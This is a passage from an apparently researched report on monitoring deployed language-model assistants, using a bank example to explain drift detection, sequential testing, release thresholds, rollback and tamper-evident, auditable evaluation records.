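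There is a reasonable case for flexible documentation, because agencies often buy through resellers, who may know little about how a developer trained a model. Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the memo allows for this and tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data. The relevant evidence also depends on how the model is used. OMB observes that political neutrality matters less than truthfulness in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

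These arguments justify flexibility about training records more than about test results. An agency can send the same paired prompts to any model it can use, regardless of who sold it or how little the vendor knows about it. It could therefore accept different documents from different vendors and still run one common test.

### The contract clause of October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many federal agencies, has since turned the principles into contract language. A June 2026 draft required contractors to ensure that LLMs were "developed and monitored" in line with the principles, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticised the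 draft.

The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of a formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the LLM answer factual questions accurately and objectively. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

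The clause partly addresses the objection to self-evaluation, because it lets the government run its own automated assessments of an LLM for bias and truthfulness and suspend the model's use at any time. But the government is not required to run these assessments, and it can decide later which other factors to assess. A vendor may therefore not know in advance which test its product has to pass.

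Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs. A contractor can do this reliably only if it tests for bias before and after each update and agrees with the agency on what counts as a material increase. A drop in a model's score from 95% to 94% on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, for example, would be within sampling error.

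## Detecting changes in performance over time

Suppose the bank's judge passes 87% of 1,000 sampled answers in March and 81% of another 1,000 in April. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large. But the scores do not show whether the assistant got worse, customers asked harder questions, or the company behind the judge updated its model. Rolling back the assistant's last update would help only if that update caused the drop.

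### Changes in the questions, the assistant and the judge

Two fixed collections help to separate these causes. The reference set holds questions, which the assistant answers afresh each time. An anchor set holds old answers that people have labelled, which the judge rescores each time. If the judge's scores on the anchor set shift by more than ordinary randomness, the judge must have changed, because everything else in that test is fixed.

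| What changed | Score on live answers | Score on the reference set | Score on the anchor set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' questions | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The assistant | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| The judge | Changes | Changes, if the judge scores it | Changes |

The table works best when only one thing changes. If the assistant develops a fault that doesn't affect its answers to the reference questions, the bank could mistake the fault for a change in what customers ask.

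A different mix of questions can lower the overall score even if the assistant answers each kind as well as before. If the assistant is 97% accurate in English and 80% accurate in Spanish, its overall accuracy falls from 96.7% to 95.3% when the share of questions in Spanish rises from 2% to 10%. Accuracy within each language stays the same, so evaluators who report the languages separately can trace the fall to the change in mix. The fall still matters, because a larger share of customers now get wrong answers.

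The right answer to a question can also change, as when the bank revises its fees. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic text, lists this "concept drift" alongside shifts in the inputs. A reference set with last year's fees would cause correct new answers to be marked wrong, so staff have to update it whenever the documents change and note the date.

Changes to a rented model are harder to notice because its supplier may not announce them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked for such changes by sending the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the web addresses through which companies offer their models. They compared the probabilities that each model gave over time to possible first words of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes were in models whose weights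 anyone can download. They estimate that the method costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year. It only works on endpoints that reveal these probabilities, and most do not.

No provider confirmed any of those changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a confirmed case, found by a system that compares the text of replies to fixed prompts. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Neither method shows whether the answers became better or worse, so the bank would treat such an alert as a reason to run its reference set.

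### What changed inputs can show

The bank can monitor its inputs without scoring any answers. It can track monthly changes in the share of questions in each language and on each topic, the length of questions, or how often the document search finds nothing. These measures take little work, are available immediately, and can reveal a new group of questions that deserves its own sample.

But a statistically clear change in the inputs may hardly matter. If Spanish questions rise from 2,000 to 2,200 out of 100,000, z is 3.1 and overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 percentage points. A serious fault can also occur without any change in the inputs. For example, the assistant may keep quoting an old fee table while customers ask the same questions as before.

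An experiment with AI models for mobile networks shows that input drift can be only weakly linked to model error. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) set alarms to each go off in 5% of normal periods, then tested them under other radio conditions. The alarm based on input drift went off in 38% of periods in which the model's error had grown by at least half, and in 31% of periods in which it had grown by a fifth or less. An alarm based on an estimate of the error went off in 82% and 9% of these periods, respectively. Averaging over five periods improved the error-based alarm, but it made the input-drift alarm go off in 53% of the periods in which the error had grown by a fifth or less.

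Even when a shift in inputs is harmful, its cause may be unclear. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. If Spanish questions disappear from the bank's log, Spanish-speaking customers may have stopped using the assistant, or the language detector may have broken.

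Performance measures can also change for harmless reasons. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied models that predict which US borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, but the models' scores may still be just as closely related to who repays early. Xu held that relationship fixed and redrew at random which loans were repaid each month. This reproduced 78% (uncertainty range 57% to 100%) of the monthly variance in a standard measure of how well one model ranked borrowers, so most of that variance could arise without any change in the relationship.

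Some newer methods try to detect harmful shifts without labels. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, watch for disagreement between models, for example. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that the guarantees of fully label-free methods rest on assumptions that are difficult to check. They use prediction-powered inference instead, which needs a small human-labelled sample. Their alarm goes off only when they are confident of this:

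average error since release > error before release + tolerance

This defines harm directly, but the average changes slowly once a system has been running for a long time. Suppose 4% of answers fail for a year and 10% fail after that. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the average would take nearly two and a half months to pass the limit, even if the bank measured every error perfectly.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

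A single significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. But if the bank tests each day's answers separately, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month. Over a year, a false alarm is practically certain, as Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working*.

If the bank uses all the data collected so far in each test, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows. With a test after each equal batch, it is about 14% after five batches and about 19% after ten. Each time the amount of data doubles, the new half can push the result past the threshold by chance. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated continuous testing and found false-alarm rates more than double the intended level after 10,000 observations. If testing continues without limit, the rate approaches 100%.

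Scientists make the same mistake when they check their results and stop collecting data as soon as they find significance. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding to collect more data. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that the data alone may not reveal this practice. An assessor who sees one significant result therefore needs to know how often the bank checked its results.

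Control charts are an older way to limit false alarms. The bank plots each month's score and sets limits three standard errors from the normal level. With 1,000 answers a month and a normal accuracy of 95%, the limits are about 92.9% and 97.1%. When performance is stable, about one point in 370 falls outside the limits, so a monthly chart rarely gives a false alarm, while a daily one gives about one a year. But small changes can go unnoticed for a long time. If accuracy fell to 94%, the chart would take 13 months on average to show it.

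The Page-Hinkley test is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds them up. It subtracts the average so far and a small allowance from each new error score and keeps a running total of the results. The alarm goes off when this total rises above its lowest point by more than a set threshold. The user has to choose the threshold, usually by trying the test on data without drift, and the resulting false-alarm rate holds only for the length of time tested.

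### Betting against the 5% claim

An e-process is a test that remains valid however often people check the results. It works like a series of bets against a claim. Suppose the provider claims that at most 5% of answers fail. A doubter starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that each reviewed answer will fail. Each failed answer multiplies the wealth by 4.8, each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8, and the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

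| Failures in the first 20 answers | Wealth after 20 answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 90 |

Five failures in 20 answers set off the alarm. With four failures, the wealth ends just below the threshold of 20, although it would have crossed the threshold earlier if all four had come within the first 18 answers.

The multipliers make the bet fair if exactly 5% of answers fail:

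0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24 + 0.76 = 1

At a failure rate of 3%, the expected multiplier is 0.92. So if the provider's claim is true, the doubter cannot expect to gain from any bet or any plan for when to stop.

This limits how often the alarm can be false. Suppose the doubter stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If that happened with a probability above 5%, the expected wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible when every bet is fair or unfavourable. The mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, state Ville's inequality as:

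P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

With c = 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole test. The bank can check the wealth after every answer and stop at any time.

The guarantee holds only if the next answer has at most a 5% chance of failing, whatever has happened so far. Linked errors within a conversation break this condition, so the bank should again review only one answer per conversation. It also has to choose each bet before seeing the answer's score.

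#### Choosing the size of the bet

The factors 4.8 and 0.8 come from comparing the claimed failure rate of 5% with a suspected rate of 24%:

0.24 / 0.05 = 4.8 and 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8

If the true failure rate is 24%, the alarm goes off after about 20 answers on average. But this bet is too aggressive for detecting smaller increases. The wealth tends to shrink when the failure rate is below about 12.5%, so the bank might never get an alarm if failures only doubled to 10%.

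For a suspected rate of 10%, the same calculation gives factors of 2 and 0.947. If the true rate is 10%, the alarm takes around 160 answers on average. A bank that does not know what rate to expect can divide its starting wealth between several bets and track their total. Polson and colleagues show that such mixtures keep the guarantee, though each bet starts with less, so it takes longer to reach the threshold.

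Long periods of good performance can also delay detection of a later decline. If 4% of the first 1,000 answers fail, the gentler bet loses almost all its wealth. If the failure rate then rises to 10%, it would take nearly 1,200 more answers just to recover those losses.

Resetting the wealth to 1 each month would solve this, but the 5% limit would then apply to each month separately, so the chance of a false alarm within a year could reach about 46%. Xu's restarted test instead guarantees that false alarms come after at least 20 months on average.

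Farran keeps the original guarantee by setting aside part of the initial wealth for each possible starting date. The share for date t is 1/(t(t + 1)), and the shares add up to 1. If the bank counts dates in months, the bet that starts in month 12 gets 1/156 of the initial wealth. At a failure rate of 10%, it would need about 400 answers to set off the alarm. That is slower than a fresh start but much faster than recovering a year of losses.

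An alarm is strong evidence that the failure rate is above 5%, but the absence of an alarm does not show that the claim is true. The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct. If the bank used its LLM judge's raw verdicts, the alarm would soon go off for an assistant that is 95% accurate, because the judge would mark 13% of the assistant's answers as failures.

### Was it the assistant or the judge?

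*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses two e-processes to distinguish a decline in the system from a change in the judge. A cheap LLM judge scores every output and a stronger one scores a sample. The main e-process tests for a fall in the strong judge's scores, using the cheap judge's scores to make the estimates more precise. The other tests whether the gap between the strong judge's scores and human labels has changed on an anchor set of 200 outputs. The strong judge rescores one anchor after every five live outputs.

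Li's rule for reading the two alarms is as follows:

- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is that nothing has drifted.
- If only the anchor alarm goes off, the judge has changed.
- If only the main alarm goes off, the system has changed.
- If both go off, the verdict is "judge" unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of outputs after the main one.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of live outputs. Without it, the main alarm could go off first, and the team would blame the system for a change in the judge.

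Li tested the method on two public datasets, one of chatbot responses and one of summaries. Li ran each test 60 times, using 1,200 outputs per run with a change after the first 300. In the real judge update, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. On the chatbot responses, the anchor alarm went off in all 60 runs, typically about 500 outputs after the change. Li's comparison with other methods gives a detection rate of 97%, so two of these alarms probably came before the update. On the summaries, the method detected the update in 50 of 60 runs.

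The other methods did worse on the same chatbot data:

| Method | False alarms on stable streams | Detection of the real update |
|---|---|---|
| Li's e-process | 3% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test, repeated after every observation | 75% | 73% |
| Page-Hinkley test | 8% | 8% |

The z-test raised an alarm on three out of four streams in which nothing changed, so its detections are weak evidence of a real change. The Page-Hinkley test raised alarms no more often after the update than without one.

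In Li's tests, the method never attributed the generous judge's effect on scores to the system, partly because the main alarm reacts only to falling scores and a more generous judge raises them. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test. The method wrongly attributed that change to the system in 29 of 120 runs on the chatbot data with a waiting period of 50 outputs, and in 10 of 120 with a waiting period of 300.

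The size of the anchor set matters even more. With only 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 outputs, the method detected the generous update in 4 of 60 runs. In a test with an artificially harsher judge, it attributed the lower scores to the system rather than the judge in 48 of 60 runs.

Li's recommended setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. A version costing 21% as much missed most real declines in the system. At Li's prices, the strong judge could score all 100,000 of the bank's answers for $156 a month, so the recommended setup would save only about $56. Labelling 200 anchors at three minutes each would take people ten hours. The better reason to use Li's method is to learn which part has changed.

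#### Separate alarms for each group

Li's results also support monitoring strata separately. When a mild decline affected only one topic, a single e-process covering all topics never detected it, but separate e-processes for each topic did. At the bank, a fall in accuracy in Spanish from 80% to 60% would lower overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

Each added alarm raises the chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance at 5%, the bank would raise each alarm's threshold from 20 to 40 if it monitored two languages separately, or to 200 if it monitored ten groups. Li's anchor set combines all topics, so a test on it could miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic. The bank should therefore include enough Spanish answers among its anchors to test them separately.

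#### Limits of the evidence

The experiments are semi-synthetic. The outputs, the human labels and two of the three changes to the judge are real. Li created the third change by lowering the judge's scores. Li also assembled the streams from fixed datasets and chose when each change happened. To simulate a worse system, Li drew outputs that the strong judge had scored poorly and the cheap judge had scored well. All the changes were sudden, but a real assistant might decline slowly, and its customers' questions might change at the same time.

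When the system and the judge both change, the rule reports only the judge's change. This is reasonable, because nobody can trust the judge's scores until people have checked it again, but it could delay finding a real fault. Even when the judge did not change, the method missed the decline in 17 of 60 runs on the chatbot data.

Anchors can also go out of date. If the bank revises its fees, the judge needs the fee table that applied when the assistant wrote the anchor answer. Otherwise, its verdict will differ from a label that was right at the time. An unchanged judge can also make different errors on answers from a new version of the assistant, as Fiedler's comparison of two models showed. The bank cannot detect this with the anchor set, which contains only old answers, so it still needs fresh human labels after an update.

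### Comparing versions before a release

Planned changes are easier to test, because the provider can run the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose 1,000 cases include 40 that only the old version answers correctly and 15 that only the new one does. McNemar's test, the same calculation that compared answers for Mary and María, ignores the cases on which the versions agree:

z = (40 − 15) / √(40 + 15) = 3.4

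Accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, and chance would produce a fall this clear less than once in 1,000 times. If the provider had tested each version on a different 1,000 cases and found accuracies of 96% and 93.5%, z would be only 2.5.

An unchanged model can give different answers when it is rerun. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran a small Llama model on about 25,000 benchmark questions, sometimes with different software or hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but about as many improved as got worse, so the number of changed answers is a poor measure of decline. Two compressed versions of the model changed 8.7% and 9.0% of answers, but accuracy fell significantly only in the second.

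That fall was 0.8 percentage points, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. On a larger Llama model, the test also detected a fall of 0.3 points. A rule that blocks a release only when accuracy falls by more than two points would allow both.

Kübler and colleagues also found a way to shorten such tests. On one benchmark of 12,032 questions, they ran the original model ten times with some added randomness and removed the 5,604 questions on which its result never changed. The shorter set kept more than 85% of the changed answers in two later comparisons. The bank could do the same for routine updates, but it should run the full set before major ones, because a new model may fail on questions that the old one always got right. The shorter set also does not measure overall accuracy.

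### Release thresholds

A release threshold states in advance which results allow a new version to go live. "No significant decline" is a poor threshold because a small test can easily miss one. It is better to set the largest acceptable drop and require evidence that the real drop is smaller. If b cases get worse, c get better and n is the total, the standard error of the drop is:

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

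Suppose the provider and the bank accept a drop of at most one percentage point. In a test of 1,000 cases, the new version does worse than the old one on 20 and better on 15. The measured drop of 0.5 points is not statistically significant, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop is about 1.5 points, so the new version does not pass. With the same proportions in 4,000 cases, the bound falls to just under one point, so the new version passes.

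The bank should not rely on this rule alone, because small drops can add up. Ten releases that each lose half a percentage point would take accuracy from 97% to 92%. The bank should also require a minimum accuracy for each language and set a separate limit for serious failures. A version that improves 50 answers about opening hours but reveals one customer's balance should not pass just because its average went up.

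Thresholds that depend on a model's own scores need recalibrating when the model changes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a system that should miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. After a smaller model replaced the original, the miss rate was 16.4% with calibration data from the old model and 9.9% with data from the new one. If the assistant hands questions to staff whenever its confidence falls below a set level, the provider should recalculate that level for each new model. The update may also require a new legal assessment.

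### Gradual release and rollback

Even a good test set leaves out some of what customers will ask, so a provider can release a new version gradually, giving it first to a small share of customers and increasing the share if no alarm goes off. The provider should choose these customers at random and keep each one on the same version, so that nobody gets contradictory answers in the same conversation. Comparing the new version's results with the old version's from the same days shows whether a drop in performance comes from the update or from something that affects both versions.

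How long each stage should last depends on how small a problem the bank wants to detect. If 5% of customers use the new version, it gives about 167 answers a day. If people score all of these answers and use an e-process suited to the size of the problem, detecting a failure rate of 10% instead of 5% takes about a day. Detecting a rate of 6% takes about 3,000 answers, or 18 days. The 24 to 48 hours suggested in the earlier study of prompt changes are therefore enough to detect large faults but not small ones.

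After an alarm, the usual options include going back to an earlier version, sending answers for human review, or switching off one feature. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists similar responses and notes that a change may also invalidate earlier calibration. If the alarm concerns serious harm, the bank should act first and look for the cause afterwards. If the score falls slightly, it makes sense to check the anchor set and rerun the reference set on both versions before reversing anything.

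A rollback works only if the provider has kept the old prompt, settings and search component together, and the company that rents out the model still offers the old version. If the documents have also changed since that release, the restored assistant must use the current fee table, not the old one. A rollback cannot undo a card order or correct what a customer has already read, so the bank also needs a list of the customers who received answers from the faulty version.

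## Making test records complete and verifiable

Months after a rollback, somebody may ask why the bank acted and whether its figures were right. They will have only the record to go on, and they can learn little from a score alone. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) cites published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on the same multiple-choice exam. The evaluators had used different test code. The researchers collected results for 22,235 models, and in 98% of the entries the service that ran the model was missing or marked as unknown.

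### What an evaluation record contains

The table shows the doubt that each field removes, and how the bank could fill in its record for March.

| Field | Doubt it removes | Bank's entry for run 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Did the bank choose the target after seeing the score? | At least 95% of all answers correct, one-sided 95% lower bound, agreed in January (run 15 covers Spanish) |
| System version | Does the score belong to this assistant? | Assistant 4.1, with its model, prompt, search settings and documents |
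| Judge version | Could another judge or prompt explain the score? | Model, prompt and settings, fixed on 28 February |
| Sampling plan | Did somebody pick easy answers? | 1,000 random answers for the judge and 200 more for calibration |
| Item-level outputs and scores | Do the totals match the individual results? | File with 1,200 answers, all verdicts and 200 human labels |
| Calibration data | How often is the judge wrong? | It passed 168 of 188 correct answers and 4 of 12 wrong ones |
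| Code | Did a calculation error produce the result? | Revision number of the scoring script |
| Exclusions | Did failures disappear from the count? | 31 staff test messages, listed by number |
| Interval | How far could chance have moved the result? | 94.2%, interval 91.1% to 97.3%, lower bound 91.6% |
| Failed runs | Did the bank repeat the test until it liked the result? | Run 13 stopped after 212 answers when the judge's service failed; partial scores attached |
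| Reviewer and action | Did anybody act on the result? | Head of customer service: 95% not demonstrated; staff to label 3,000 English answers next quarter |

The record should include the judge's prompt because Dussert found that even the order of its questions can change the verdicts. If the bank doesn't know a setting, it should write "unknown", because a reader could assume an empty field means the default.

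Item-level data let an assessor regroup the results, for example by language. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes a shared format for such data, with a unique identifier for each test item and separate entries for the response, the model and the score.

### VERA: tying documents to test runs

At BNP Paribas, engineers run the tests, while model owners and business managers approve the systems. Quériaux and colleagues describe three problems that this caused and that led them to build VERA, the dashboard based on COMPL-AI:

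- **Access.** Reviewers could not run the tests themselves. An engineer brought a summary slide to the meeting, and nobody could look behind its numbers.
- **Opacity.** Scores had no link to the tests that produced them. When a reviewer asked what lay behind a model's 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI, somebody had to search a 209-line log for ten responses.
- **Traceability.** Staff wrote the release documents after the run. If engineers then repeated the run, the documents could describe results that no longer matched.

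With VERA, a reviewer starts the tests in a browser and can open any score to see the benchmarks and a sample response. Each run generates its own documents and stores them with the individual outputs, the code revision and a digest (a short string calculated from the contents). This lets a later reader check which run a figure came from.

In a small study, ten employees used the raw files to answer six factual questions about an evaluation, then used VERA to answer six similar questions. Correct answers rose from 27 to 42 out of 60, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.016). The median time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

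All ten participants used the raw files before the dashboard, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The dashboard's links also opened pages already filtered for the question. Nine of the participants were AI researchers, not the compliance and risk staff for whom the bank built VERA. None of the paper's test runs were used in a release decision, so the study does not show that VERA leads to better decisions.

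The raw files worked better than VERA for one question, which asked how many benchmarks had been completed. Seven people answered correctly from the raw files, but only three did so with VERA, which groups benchmarks by requirement. A good record should include a plain list of benchmarks as well as the summary.

### How hashes, signatures and timestamps expose changes

VERA's digest is an example of a hash. Together with signatures and timestamps, hashes can reveal whether somebody altered a record after the test:

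1. The bank calculates the record's hash using a public formula. Changing a single verdict from "wrong" to "correct" gives a completely different hash, and with a sound formula it is practically impossible to make another file with the same one.
2. The reviewer signs the hash with a secret key. Anybody can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the secret one.
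3. The bank sends the hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and signs both. The service never sees the record itself.
4. The bank includes March's hash in April's record, April's in May's, and so on.
5. An assessor recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed and dated ones.

If the bank changed March's record in June, it could recalculate all the later hashes, but it could not get a new timestamp dated March. Without an outside service, the bank could rewrite the entire chain. An earlier paper by Arslan Brömme, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), similarly argues that logs an operator keeps for itself may reveal tampering but still require readers to trust the operator.

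*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out the limits of hashes, signatures and timestamps. A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not that its contents are true. A signature shows which key was used, but not whether the signer was honest or authorized to sign. A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not when the events in it took place.

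### Results that nobody recorded

A record can be misleading even when all three methods work perfectly. The bank could count every polite answer as correct, or sample only the easiest questions. A provider could also repeat a test and keep only the best result. With twenty fresh samples, an assistant just below the 95% threshold has a 64% chance of passing at least once, and the record of that passing test would have a valid hash, signature and timestamp.

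*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test models privately without publishing every score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. To see how a company could benefit from this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is convincing regardless of who ran it.

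#### Plans fixed in advance

A timestamped plan stops evaluators from changing the rules after they see the scores. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a template for such a plan, covering the prompts, settings, sample size, statistical test and treatment of invalid outputs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, also calls for developers to report which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand.

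*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low costs make preregistered plans more necessary, because nothing else discourages people from trying one version after another. It is responding to the objection that such plans are pointless when a test costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

But an evaluator can try many prompts in secret and then register the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose running the registered test on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. When a set-up had produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next about 73% of the time, so the method reduces the problem but does not remove it. The bank has an easier option, which is to register its plan for testing next month's answers before those answers exist.

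#### Numbered runs

Batzner and colleagues give each run a unique identifier, so two conflicting results both stay visible. Consecutive numbers, unlike random identifiers, also reveal a missing run, provided the software assigns each number before the test starts and nobody can run the test without one.

Brömme suggests a simple measure of coverage:

C = M / N

Coverage is M divided by N, where N is the number of records that should exist and M is the number of those that do. If the contract requires separate English and Spanish tests every month, N is 24 a year. If 22 of those records exist, coverage is 92%. N has to come from the contract because a count based on the log would leave out missing runs.

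Even full coverage does not rule out extra tests that nobody recorded, but invoices can help reveal them. If the bank's records show 1,200 judged answers in March but the judge's supplier billed the bank for 6,000, an assessor should ask about the other 4,800.

#### Samples drawn by an outsider

A provider that knows the test questions can prepare for them. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built a model that scored over 99% on a known test set and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. They propose freezing the model before anyone draws the test data.

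The bank could timestamp a numbered list of the month's answers and use a later public lottery result to select the sample. This would prevent manipulation of the selection and let anyone repeat it. But an answer missing from the list could never be selected, so the assessor should compare the list's length with the number of answers the bank's app displayed.

An outside auditor can check a provider's scores by rescoring a random sample of the answers. A provider that scores 2,500 answers has to falsify 50 scores to exaggerate its accuracy by two percentage points. If the auditor rechecks 150 random answers, the chance of missing all 50 is about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 5%. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) prove more generally that detecting an exaggeration of size g takes provider work that grows with 1/g², but auditor scoring that grows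 only with 1/g. With real users' data, the auditor still has to collect the full sample itself.

Honest disagreement between reviewers limits how small an exaggeration this method can reliably catch. Couteau and colleagues require g to be more than twice the average disagreement between the two parties' scores. If two careful reviewers disagree on 3% of answers, the auditor can only count on catching exaggerations of more than six percentage points.

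### Repeating a test

An assessor can check the result by recalculating it from the stored scores, rescoring the stored answers, or asking the assistant the questions again. Recalculation should give exactly the same result. Rescoring with an LLM judge may change a few verdicts, and new answers will change more of them. If an assistant is 95% accurate, scores from two separate samples of 1,000 answers will usually be within 1.9 points of each other, so a smaller gap is no reason to doubt the first result.

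Item-level data help explain larger gaps. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 public benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the official ones. On one factual benchmark, about 92% of the individual scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness. On another, one model's official answers were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced text. On a third, the two runs used different examples because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. These causes could not have been distinguished using the averages alone.

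If the supplier withdraws a hosted model, nobody can rerun the test on it. The bank can still recalculate the old result and have people or another judge rescore the answers, if it kept them. It should also run the reference set on the old and new models while both are available. Under Thomas and colleagues' template, evaluators decide in advance what they will do if a model is withdrawn.

### Inspection without full disclosure

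The more an assessor sees, the easier it is to check a result. But the bank's record contains details of customers' debts and the provider's prompt. Test questions also lose their value once the provider knows them.

A Merkle tree allows partial inspection. The bank hashes each answer separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, which it timestamps. It can later show an assessor 50 of the 1,200 answers, each with about 11 other hashes that prove it belonged to the original set. The bank can also delete one customer's answer and still prove that the others belonged to the set. It should add a random number to each answer before hashing, or somebody could guess a short answer and confirm the guess by hashing it.

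#### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer whose contents even its owner cannot read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used one to test a model without revealing the model to the auditor or the test to the provider. Each party encrypts its files before loading them. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data.

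Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the full version on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The cost was about 48 times as high, mostly because the prototype had to run on a general-purpose processor. They expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce this to about five times. Everyone still has to trust the hardware's maker, and the signed score applies only to the compressed model.

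#### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular text without requiring trust in any hardware. The main obstacle has been the computation required. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite a system that needs almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters.

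By November, that was out of date. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but costs only 6.4 cents for a request of this length, or $64 for 1,000 of them. Checking each proof takes about 19 seconds on one processor core.

The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. This version and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, so the proof would apply to the answers customers receive only if the provider served them this version. Sable also does not keep the model's parameters secret, which limits it to models that anyone can download. Solberg describes a system from Anthropic, FlashProve, that hides the parameters and works on a model with 400 billion of them, but by default each proof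 checks only one token.

Proving only a sample of the computation takes less time but is less likely to catch a false part. In an experiment in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), proving seven of 47 parts took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them, but if one of the parts open to sampling had been false, the chance of checking it would have been 11%.

For the bank, a proof would rule out one kind of fraud, in which the provider tests a better model than the one it supplies. It would not show that the answers were correct. If an LLM judge scored them, the assessor would need a proof of the judge's outputs too.

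### Linking the claim to the records

Even a complete set of records needs an argument for why the claim follows from them. Engineers in safety-critical industries write this argument as an assurance case, which breaks a claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Brömme proposes a similar structure for AI records, in which each claim comes with its supporting method, assumptions and limits.

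Suppose the bank follows up on March's result by having staff read 3,000 randomly selected English answers from April to June. They mark 2,895 (96.5%) as correct. The one-sided lower bound is 95.9%, so the bank concludes that at least 95% of English answers in that quarter were correct. A sceptical assessor could challenge every step of this reasoning.

| Reasoning | Records | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
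| The sample represents the quarter | Timestamped list of answers, lottery result | If the list omits 1% of answers and all of those are wrong, the bound falls just below 95% |
| The labels are right | Rubric, labels, a second reviewer's labels | If reviewers overlooked one in five wrong answers, the bound falls to 94.9% |
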